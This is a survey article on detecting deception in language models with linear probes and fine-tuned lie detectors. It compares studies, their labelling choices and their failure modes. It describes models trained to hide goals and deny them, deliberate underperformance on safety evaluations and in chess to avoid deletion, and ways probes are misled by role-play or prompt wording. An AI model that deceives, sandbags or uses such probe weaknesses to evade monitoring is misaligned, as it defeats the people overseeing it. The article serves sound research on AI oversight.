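Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, used two training sets, one pairing simple statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other containing replies to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic behaviour by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In one test the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies.

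These results are impressive because the training examples were very different from the tests, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes too weak for a robust defence against deception.

The share of deceptive replies caught was also less reliable than the AUROC. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found an error in how the released code set the threshold. The paper described averaging the probe's scores over each ordinary reply and finding the level that 1% of those averages exceeded, but the code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the replies. After they corrected this, the share caught in the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, though the error would not have changed the AUROC.

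The same kind of probe did much worse on a smaller model. Natarajan and colleagues tested it on ten sets of replies from Gemma 2 9B, and the average AUROC was 0.689. The score was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set of MASK questions about known facts.

The activations did contain information that separated honest from deceptive replies. When the researchers trained a new probe on 80% of each test set and tested it on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. But such a probe can use any difference between the honest and deceptive replies in that set, even one unrelated to deception.

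Natarajan and colleagues varied four training choices across their 2,000 probes and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each one explained. They later repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer of the model | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to use | 0.6% | 0.3% |

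The exact percentages depend on the options the researchers tried. They wrote 57 new pairs of instructions, including some controls aimed at non-deceptive behaviour, but compared only three layers of Gemma. A wider range of layers might have explained more. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any instruction to deceive produces the same internal state and a probe simply learns to detect it, because the wording would then hardly matter.

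Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are several kinds of deceptive intent and that each needs its own probe. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The best single probe had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.797 when they chose the best of the 16 for each test. The second figure is somewhat inflated because they chose each probe after seeing the test results. In a fairer check, they picked the best probe using half of a test set and tried it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

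So some probes do suit some tests better, but it isn't clear that this is because they detect the kind of deception they are named for. On artificial tests written for each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the best three in only eight of the 16 cases. Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied instructions on prompted lies from 31 models. Median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, fell slightly from 0.84 to 0.81.

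### Twelve ways to make a model lie

Instructing a model to deceive reveals what the researcher wants. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, instead mostly used situations that gave models a reason to lie. The researchers built 12 settings and collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families. In one setting, a model plays a family's spokesperson and denies a conviction that it confirms when asked neutrally. In another, a model learns that its developers will delete it if it plays chess too well. It then picks a poor move and stands by it.

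Their labels relied on elicited belief, so an answer given under pressure was a candidate lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer. GPT-5 then reviewed each candidate with full information about how it arose, and about 25% of the labels changed. In a setting that tested whether models judge a message differently when it appears to be their own, 46% changed. One problem was that a model unsure of its answer may give a different one the second time by chance. If the new answer happens to match the user's opinion, it would be labeled a lie under the original method.

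Hopkins and colleagues used fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as detectors in this study, not probes. The models read a transcript and answered whether it contained a lie. A fine-tuned model computes its own activations and could in principle learn to use the same information as a probe, so the results are relevant, but a failure by these models doesn't prove that a probe would fail.

AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, hardly better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and combining more kinds of lie in training didn't help. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised deliberate underperformance. One exception was a detector trained on models that denied they could do a task with text characters. It worked well on the chess games, where the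 model also pretended to be less able than it was. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

Random labeling mistakes can't explain this drop, because they would also have lowered the detectors' scores on familiar kinds of lie, where they reached an AUROC of 0.95. If a random quarter of the lies and a random quarter of the truths were mislabeled, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75, the same as the result on new kinds of lie. Consistent mistakes are a greater concern. If researchers had labeled agreeing with the user as lying, a detector could learn to detect agreement, score well on similar examples and be useless on chess.

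Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that some of the models may not have known they were saying anything false. In one setting, a model learns from earlier examples that a star marks the right answer. It then picks a starred wrong answer and gives a plausible explanation that doesn't mention the star. This explanation is labeled a lie about the model's reasoning, but the part of the computation that writes it may have no access to the reason for the choice, in which case there was no lie for the detector to find.

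### Models trained to keep a secret

Another way to create a known lie is to train a secret into a model and then ask about it. Cooney and colleagues made 13 such models from two versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open model. They wrote instructions describing a secret, collected the replies a model gave while following them, and had another model tidy up those replies. They then trained the original model on the edited replies without the instructions. Some of the resulting models assumed that every user was a woman, or that every user was a man, and denied doing so. Others invented citations, promoted themselves in comparisons with other models, or deliberately gave wrong answers to maths questions asked in English.

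To exclude denials made out of habit, Cooney and colleagues kept a denial only if the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the secret. Because they had also trained the reasoning, they checked whether the belief affected new tasks. One task was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. On such tasks, the model organisms made from the older Qwen model acted on the trained belief 60% of the time, and those made from the newer one 78%. The organisms that sabotaged maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions. Other researchers had trained an earlier model organism to assume that the user was a woman, but it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

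This is better evidence of belief than a single neutral question, but it makes the test easier in one respect. The test can include only lies that some method already detects, and here that method was reading the model's reasoning. Partly for that reason, a second language model that read the reasoning was best at detecting the lies, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82.

The probes did poorly. Cooney and colleagues tested the design from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and a new one, in which researchers ask the model whether it lied and the probe reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no.

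| Probe | Measure | Lies on instruction | Trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill design | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Goldowsky-Dill design | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" design | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| "Did you lie?" design | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Both the subject of the lies and the training might have contributed to this drop. To separate the two effects, the researchers took a Qwen model without this training and instructed it to keep the user's gender secret. The "did you lie?" probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so it can detect this kind of lie when the secret is in the prompt, and the training seems to have weakened it. The older probe did no better than guessing, even on the prompted model.

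### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, got much better results from some of the same models. Their target was a knowing falsehood, and they accept any of three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

- **The conversation shows it.** If a tool reports that a test failed, the model presumably believes that the test failed.
- **The model says so when nothing pushes it to lie.** It gives one answer under pressure and reliably gives another when the researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
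- **Training required it.** The model did well in training that it could have done well in only by absorbing the claim.

Each of these can go wrong, but for different reasons, so using all three fits Browning's advice to repeat a test with different assumptions.

Their 163,016 training transcripts came from 28 sources and relied mainly on the first kind of evidence, along with facts that any competent model should know. Most examples extend a conversation in which the model gave an answer known to be true or false. The user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" and the model replies yes or no. A model that admits its answer was false counts as honest, because the label depends only on the final reply. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting an earlier lie. A newer model that checked the labels disagreed with fewer than 1% of them.

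In three further tests, the conversation does not reveal what the model believes. The first uses multiple-choice questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers add a note with an "answer key", which is sometimes wrong, and look for cases where the model follows the key without mentioning it. They then ask the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and fill in "Yes" as its reply. Their most complex probe distinguished true replies from false ones nearly perfectly on all but the smaller models.

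The second test uses politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. However, the researchers kept only answers that another model judged clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded 81–92% of all answers. Borderline answers would presumably have been harder to classify.

A reader who knew the facts could do well on both of these tests by checking which answers were wrong, without looking at activations. That isn't possible in the third test, which uses model organisms with hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven from Cooney and colleagues and trained an eighth to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips. They removed the models' written reasoning before running the probes. In the most striking comparison, the probe separated one model's false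 denials of a goal from another model's true denials of it with an AUROC of 99.5%.

Two models can differ in many ways besides honesty, since training affects their activations generally. If the Bird Labs model scored higher on everything it said, the probe would separate the two models' denials without detecting a lie. A second comparison avoids this problem by comparing each model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of other models' goals. The false and true denials then answer different questions, which might also affect the scores, but the two comparisons have different weaknesses. The second comparison gave these results.

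| What the model secretly does | AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% |
| Flatters people who seem to work at Anthropic | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes that the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
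| Gets maths questions wrong in English | 0.63 | 5% |

Probes did far better on the Bird Labs model, which the researchers trained themselves, than on the rest. On most of the other models, a probe strict enough to give few false alarms would miss more than half of the lies.

The Bird Labs model also allows a more tightly controlled test. It has its goal only when the prompt says that the user is a business customer, and behaves normally when the user is said to be on a free plan. One line of the prompt changes, while the model and the questions stay the same. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. This is strong evidence that the probe responds to something about the active goal, but it doesn't quite show that the probe responds to lying about the goal. The researchers also trained the same model to admit its goal when given a password,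 so they could check whether the probe's score falls when the model confesses.

If the free-plan result means that the model sincerely believes it has no goal in that context, an auditor who tested it only as a free user would find nothing, however good the probe was.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the failure on the maths model isn't really due to a flaw in the probe. They suggest this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it without earlier context. When they put an example of its bad maths earlier in the conversation, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst at detecting this model's lies.

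They may be right. But when the conversation already contains a wrong answer, the denial also visibly contradicts it, and the probe learned to detect such contradictions in training. The researchers also proposed their explanation after seeing the low score, a habit Mason warns welfare scientists against. The explanation would be more convincing if they used a separate test of belief to predict which new models the probe would miss.

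### A model that believes it is right

A model can also do harm without saying anything it believes to be false. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, compared two models that were hostile to users in almost the same situations. One was meant to know its hostility was harmful, and the other was meant to believe it was protecting people. Probes detected the first at least 95% of the time and almost entirely missed the second.

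In Mistral 7B, one of the models Haralambiev used, the probe could not usefully distinguish the version meant to believe it was right from the ordinary, harmless model. In one group of middle layers, it flagged 21% of cases from that version and 33% from the ordinary model, compared with 96% from the version meant to be knowingly hostile. In other layers, it flagged the version meant to believe it was right more often, but it flagged the ordinary model about as often or more.

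The labels again depend on a presumption, because Haralambiev trained the models towards these two states but does not claim to have fully produced them. The second model may have only partly believed that hostility was right. If it did believe this, a lie detector that did not flag it was working correctly, but a developer who had installed the probe to catch dangerous behaviour would still have missed a dangerous model. Similarly, a cortisol test misses animals that suffer without any rise in cortisol.

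### Why the studies disagree

Several other results are less favourable than FAR.AI's. EleutherAI, a research group, entered a contest in July 2026 in which 19 teams tried to detect lies by three families of models. The organisers' own probes were inconsistent. On the easier of two test sets, one of them had an AUROC of 0.95 on a Qwen model but 0.475 on Nemotron. On the harder set, most of the probes' results were close to guessing. EleutherAI also tested five linear probes on new material, and each ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset.

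More varied training data could explain the difference. Cooney and colleagues trained their "did you lie?" probe only on answers to questions about which country a famous city is in, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used data from 28 sources. But Hopkins and colleagues found no benefit from mixing several kinds of lie, although they used only about 5,000 examples for each detector. The way the examples are built may also explain some of the difference. When honest and dishonest final replies each follow both true and false answers, the probe can no longer rely on many shortcuts.

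A varied training set may also make a test less new than it seems. Hollinsworth and colleagues' training set includes right and wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the answer-key test uses questions from the same exam. The tests of hidden goals are less similar to the training material.

**A more powerful probe** accounts for part of the gap. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their most complex probe with the "did you lie?" probe on the seven shared designs, and the median AUROC was 0.94 for theirs and 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. When they trained simple one-layer probes on their own data, the median was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The design of the probe therefore explains about half of the gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst. The researchers have not separated the effects of the training data, the questions and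 the choice of honest examples, which make up the rest.

In this comparison, however, their probe read each denial with the model's reasoning still in view. That reasoning included the secret, so the probe could detect a visible contradiction, as it had in training. When they removed the reasoning and asked a follow-up question, the median for the same seven models was 0.90, though the set of honest replies was also different. Complexity then made almost no difference across all eight models. The median was 0.90 for an average of six linear probes with about 31,000 adjustable numbers, and 0.91 for the complex probe, which has 7.6 million, although the complex probe was clearly better on the answer-key test. For hidden goals, reading several layers and asking a good follow-up question may matter more than the size of the probe.

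Probes seem to do better on larger or more capable models. Cooney and colleagues found that all their detectors tended to improve with model capability when the lies were prompted. On the political questions, the FAR.AI probes had AUROCs of 0.61–0.80 on a model with 2 billion parameters and at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion or more. Size alone can't explain the conflict, because Hopkins and colleagues' largest fine-tuned model and the Qwen models with hidden goals all have 27 billion parameters, though the Qwen models are far more capable. Capability isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Cooney and colleagues' probes did poorly on those Qwen models.

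How researchers define the label probably matters at least as much as any of these. Hollinsworth and colleagues excluded most of the doubtful cases by requiring ten identical answers, dropping borderline political replies and keeping only lies that showed up in the model's reasoning. Hopkins and colleagues included role-play and flattery, where it is debatable whether the model is lying. The same detector would score better on Hollinsworth's labels than on Hopkins's.

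Labels based on belief can also reward a detector for checking facts. EleutherAI's best method without activations used a small language model that answered each question itself and then looked for false claims in the reply. Its average AUROC was 0.926, much higher than that of any of the organisers' probes. The method would not help with a model's denial of a secret goal, because nobody can look up whether the denial is true. Such denials are therefore a better test of whether a probe detects anything that the text doesn't reveal.

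The results for those denials differ partly because the studies report different statistics. At a 2% false positive rate, the FAR.AI probe detected a median of 37% of the lies from the seven shared designs. Its balanced accuracy was therefore roughly (0.37 + 0.98)/2, or 0.68, close to the 0.65 Cooney and colleagues reported for their probe. The comparison is rough and favours FAR.AI, which set each threshold using the same model's honest denials, while Cooney and colleagues used ordinary chat. A developer without labelled denials from a suspect model would have to set the threshold as Cooney and colleagues did.

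## What else a deception probe responds to

A probe can rank every deceptive reply above every honest one and still respond to something besides deception. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates this with two scores for whether a restaurant review praises the service. The first score equals the target, with 1 for good service and 0 for bad. The second adds half a point for good food, which is a nuisance variable here.

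| Review | Target only | Target plus half the nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. The same is true for any fraction below 1. But if the food improves and the service stays the same, only the score that includes the nuisance changes.

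Suppose role-play raises a deception probe's score by 0.5, and a developer sets the threshold at 0.3 using ordinary chat, where honest replies score about 0. The probe would raise almost no false alarms in ordinary chat, but it would flag every honest reply in which the model plays a character. To find this out in advance, the developer needs discriminant evidence, which shows that the score stays the same when other things change but deception doesn't. Cortisol fails this kind of test as a measure of distress, because pleasant excitement also raises it.

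### Edits that change only the nuisance

Klein trained probes on two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, to detect a target property that matched a nuisance property in 90% of the training examples. For instance, good service usually came with good food.

Klein then compared the probes' scores before and after edits that changed only the nuisance. People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model made the others. For example, it swapped the pronouns and first name in a surgeon's biography, and changed "doesn't work" to "fails" in a product review. Two language models checked the edits, and Klein kept only those that both accepted. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

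Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score after an edit, divided by the average score gap between the two target classes. A value of 0 means no net change, and 1 means the edit moved the score as much as a change in the target would. The table covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
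| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Writing in the first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Placebo edits typically moved the scores by only 0.01–0.06. Some equally accurate probes therefore differed several-fold in how much they responded to gender or the first person. Choosing the most accurate probe wouldn't reliably have helped, because the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38. Checking that a probe responds to its target wouldn't have helped either, because all the restaurant probes close to the best responded strongly to edits that changed the service, whether or not they also responded to the food. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, these probes had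 convergent validity, but some lacked discriminant validity.

The sensitivity came mainly from the training data. Amazon customers write in the first person about equally often in positive and negative reviews, but they use "not" and similar words about twice as often in negative ones. When Klein selected training reviews so that each nuisance matched the target 90% of the time, the probes depended on the first person at least as much as on negation.

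When Klein also trained probes on decorrelated data, in which the nuisance was equally common in both target classes, the systematic effect mostly disappeared. In the restaurant reviews, however, editing the comments about food still moved individual Qwen scores by a median of 0.25, some up and some down. One reason may be that the model represents opinions of food and service in similar directions, so a probe for one partly picks up the other.

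Two more language models read a sample of the edits and judged that 12–22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or had broken the text. More importantly, Klein tested sentiment and occupation, not deception. The experiment therefore doesn't show how strongly any deception probe responds to role-play, but it suggests that a probe will respond to it if most of the deceptive training examples involve role-play and most of the honest ones don't.

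### Honest replies that look deceptive

For deception, researchers have tried the simpler check of running probes on honest text that resembles a lie. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' two Llama probes, one trained on instructions and the other on role-play. In the new tests, the model openly said false things or handled someone else's lie:

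- **Sarcasm.** It called the Mona Lisa a "totally-not-overhyped" and unknown masterpiece, "yeah right".
- **Wrong answers only.** In a game with that rule, it described the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for flamenco-dancing vines.
- **Limited knowledge.** It spoke as a medieval peasant, who believed that the human eye can see evil spirits, or as an alien new to Earth.
- **Recital.** As an actor in rehearsal, it read out a student's false excuse about a grandmother's surgery.
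- **Paraphrase and translation.** It reworded an injured athlete's lie to a coach, or put an employee's fake illness into Spanish.

Every reply counts as honest, so every flag is a false positive.

| Honest task | Probe trained on instructions | Probe trained on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactual statements, recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
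| Alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% | Below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes detect role-play, false statements or deception as a topic rather than the intent to deceive. They add that other probes or models might do better.

Whether all of these flags are mistakes depends on what the probe is meant to detect. A model that plays "wrong answers only" presumably knows that its answer is false, so a detector of knowing falsehoods should arguably flag it, but a detector of strategic deception shouldn't. Flagging the recital is more clearly a mistake for both purposes, because reciting a line isn't asserting it. The recited lines came from replies in the role-playing data that earlier researchers had labeled deceptive, so the role-play probe may have learned from some of them, but that wouldn't explain why the other probe flagged them too.

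The lower rates may understate how readily the probe responds to things other than deception. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so that test may contain few falsehoods. The paraphrases and translations came with remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version", which may have diluted the score because the researchers averaged it over the whole reply. The tests also contain no lies, so they can't show whether a lie would have scored higher than sarcasm. If it would, a stricter threshold might exclude sarcasm and still catch lies.

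Natarajan and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their standard probe, which flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. They also trained seven control probes on instructions for behavior that isn't deceptive, such as joking, role-play or admitting ignorance. The control probes' scores correlated with one another and clustered separately from the deception probes' scores. So the deception probes don't simply detect any unusual instruction, though they may still all respond to something else besides deception.

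A probe may also respond to the instruction to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector separated lies from truthful replies almost perfectly when the model had been instructed to lie, but barely at all when it deceived without such an instruction. Mislabeled replies could explain part of this gap. One reply labeled deceptive, about the safety of a donated shipment, disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, and the detector gave both almost the same score.

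### True answers and prescribed answers

Researchers sometimes train a truth probe only on cases where the model behaves well, because they have no labeled examples of it lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains why this can leave it unclear what the probe measures. In the paper's game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the value and a rival the opposite.

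| Listener | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained to detect "this is true" therefore gets the same labels as one trained to detect "this is the prescribed answer", and the two probes end up identical. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The goat experiment had a similar flaw because its only pleasant situation involved food.

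The two interpretations lead to opposite predictions about rivals. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game well until it lied to a rival on every test trial. On those trials, a probe at the model's final layer, trained only on allies, had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value. That is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, so when the same probe is scored against the prescribed answer, its AUROC is 0.994 (1 − 0.006). Someone who took it for a truth probe could mistake the low score for evidence that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

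Such a probe could make lies look honest. If a developer compared the probe's reading with what the model says, the reading would match the lie whenever the model lied to a rival. Reversing the scores would correct the readings for rivals but make those for allies wrong, and in real use the developer may not know whether the model thinks it is talking to a rival or an ally.

When Jayabahu used the same activations but trained a probe on both ally and rival trials, the probe's AUROC for the true value on rival trials was 1.000, so the model had kept the information. But this probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a copy of that text rather than a belief. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on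 both kinds of trial could still read the value in Gemma's later layers, but none of the models lied reliably in that version.

Aliasing makes a below-chance result ambiguous but doesn't guarantee one. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the true value was, and the probes trained only on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for those models.

A related problem may explain the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues got on MASK questions about known facts, although Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused it. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that their standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The model answers truthfully,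 and the probe flags the answer as deceptive.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested this kind of confusion more directly. They had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was staged, and compared these replies with the ordinary assistant's true ones. At first each reply followed its own prompt, and a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt, so they then placed both replies after the character's prompt. In a separate test, they told the model to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in the wrong kind of brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets.

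The table gives the chance that a probe rated the true answer as more honest than the false one, for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training material | Different prompts | Same prompt | True answer breaks the format rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

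In the last column, all four probes usually gave an obedient wrong answer a higher honesty score than a disobedient right one. Sums in brackets are far from real deception, and the results vary by model. On Gemma 3 27B, for example, the probe in the bottom row scored 0.99 on the format test. The drop in the middle column is harder to dismiss. It can't be due only to testing the probes on replies that the model wouldn't have written after that prompt, because most of the earlier probes did better when the researchers put both replies after the ordinary assistant's prompt.

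### The wording of the training prompt

Rewording the prompts used to train a probe can also change what it measures. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The direction of such a probe is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tried all 36 combinations, keeping the task the same.

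Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for different wordings.

The choice of wording could reverse a conclusion about whether larger models are more aware of testing. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its score was 0.94 with one pair of prompts and −0.82 with another, although both pairs used the same announcement of a test. More test items wouldn't have fixed this, because the models' ranking depended on the wording.

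Many deception probes use contrasting prompts, as Noël's study did, though that study wasn't about deception. The study also makes it harder to interpret Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the choice of instructions explained about 70% of the variation in AUROC. They took this as evidence of several kinds of deceptive intent, but some of the variation could come from wording unrelated to intent. To separate these explanations, they could write several versions of the instructions for each kind of deception and see whether those versions give similar probes.

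Jayabahu found a related problem when comparing 14 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained separately for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as if some prompts made the model hide the truth. But a single probe trained on another prompt scored at least 0.875 on all of them. For one prompt, the separately trained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986, even though both were perfect on ally trials.

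### Control tasks

Concern about what probes learn is older than deception probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A powerful probe might succeed by memorizing which label goes with which word, even if the activations contained no grammatical information. To check this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, a control task that a probe can do well on only by memorizing.

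Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The neural network's accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo represents than the linear probe's.

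*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in the control task. The control task may therefore be too unlike language to be a fair comparison.

Later controls test for a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which steps in a model's reasoning contain enough information to recover the answer. The answer can be recovered more often from early steps, so a probe could do well just by detecting a step's position. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among steps at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC depending on the model.

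Noël adapted the idea by randomly swapping the "test" and "ordinary use" labels on the prompts. The resulting directions should carry no information about testing, but they reached 70–116% of the scores in an earlier study. This may be partly because the prompts were easy to tell apart. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993.

A random-label control can catch a probe that memorizes, but not one that detects something other than deception that the model represents, such as role-play. A deception probe could therefore have high selectivity and still flag everything the model says in character. Testing for this requires examples of honest role-play, or of deception without role-play.

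### Remedies and their cost

Researchers who have labels for the nuisance can use them to choose a probe. Klein picked the probe that did best on examples where the target and nuisance disagreed, such as good service with bad food. Klein also tried erasure, which finds the average difference in activations between examples with and without the nuisance, then removes it from the activations before training the probe. The table gives nuisance sensitivity for Qwen, with the change in AUROC in brackets.

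| Target and nuisance | Most accurate probe | Best probe where the two disagree | Best such probe when erasure is an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.00 (0.000) |

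The loss in accuracy is small, and these figures may overstate it. The nuisance usually matched the target in the test data, as it did in training, so a probe that used the nuisance had an advantage it would lose on data where the two didn't usually match.

Changing the training data can help deception probes too. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple true and false statements, and added questions with prompts that instructed the model to give the wrong answer. In those examples, giving the true answer meant disobeying the prompt, so the probe couldn't use obedience as a sign of honesty. On Llama, it separated the characters' false claims from true replies with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the prompts differed or not. It also scored 1.000 on the format test, though its training data had prepared it for that test.

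When the two replies followed different prompts, the new probe did better than every earlier one on Llama, but not on the two Gemma models. It scored 0.945 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.964 on Gemma 4 31B, while the best earlier probes scored 0.982 and 1.000. When both replies followed the same prompt, those earlier probes scored only 0.20 and 0.17, while the new one scored 0.90 and 0.99. It still performed less well on some fictional worlds. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, its AUROC on Gemma 3 was 0.69 with the same prompt.

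Natarajan and colleagues instead recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the MASK questions from 0.374 to 0.697, and a probe trained on instructions about overt lies correctly rated the Boeing answer as honest. Each probe covers less, however, so a developer has to know which kind of deception to look for. For comparisons between models, Noël proposes using many wordings. About nine would rank models reliably if they differ as much as published scores imply, but for the differences Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of wordings would have been enough without more test items.

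All of these remedies require someone to identify the nuisance. Jayabahu's also requires labeled lies, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed three tests with AUROCs of at least 0.99: the format test, one for how likely the model was to give an answer, and one for whether a character believed the answer. This is the same probe whose AUROC fell to 0.17 when true and false replies followed the same character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that it probably responds to another nuisance that they haven't identified.

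## Whether probes agree with self-reports, behaviour and interventions

Even if developers can't identify every factor other than deception that affects a probe's score, they can compare the probe with measures that those factors are unlikely to affect. For example, they can ask the model whether it lied, look at what it does next, or alter its activations and see how its behaviour changes. If the results agree with the probe's score, deception becomes a more plausible explanation for that score.

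### Asking the model

Hopkins and colleagues asked models about the lies in their 12 settings before any fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, identified the lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question. Smaller models did little better than guessing.

Models of every size did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a part may avoid breaking character when addressed directly. But the prompts also differed in other ways. The simplest direct question allowed only a one-letter answer, while the third-person version asked for an explanation and a score from 1 to 100.

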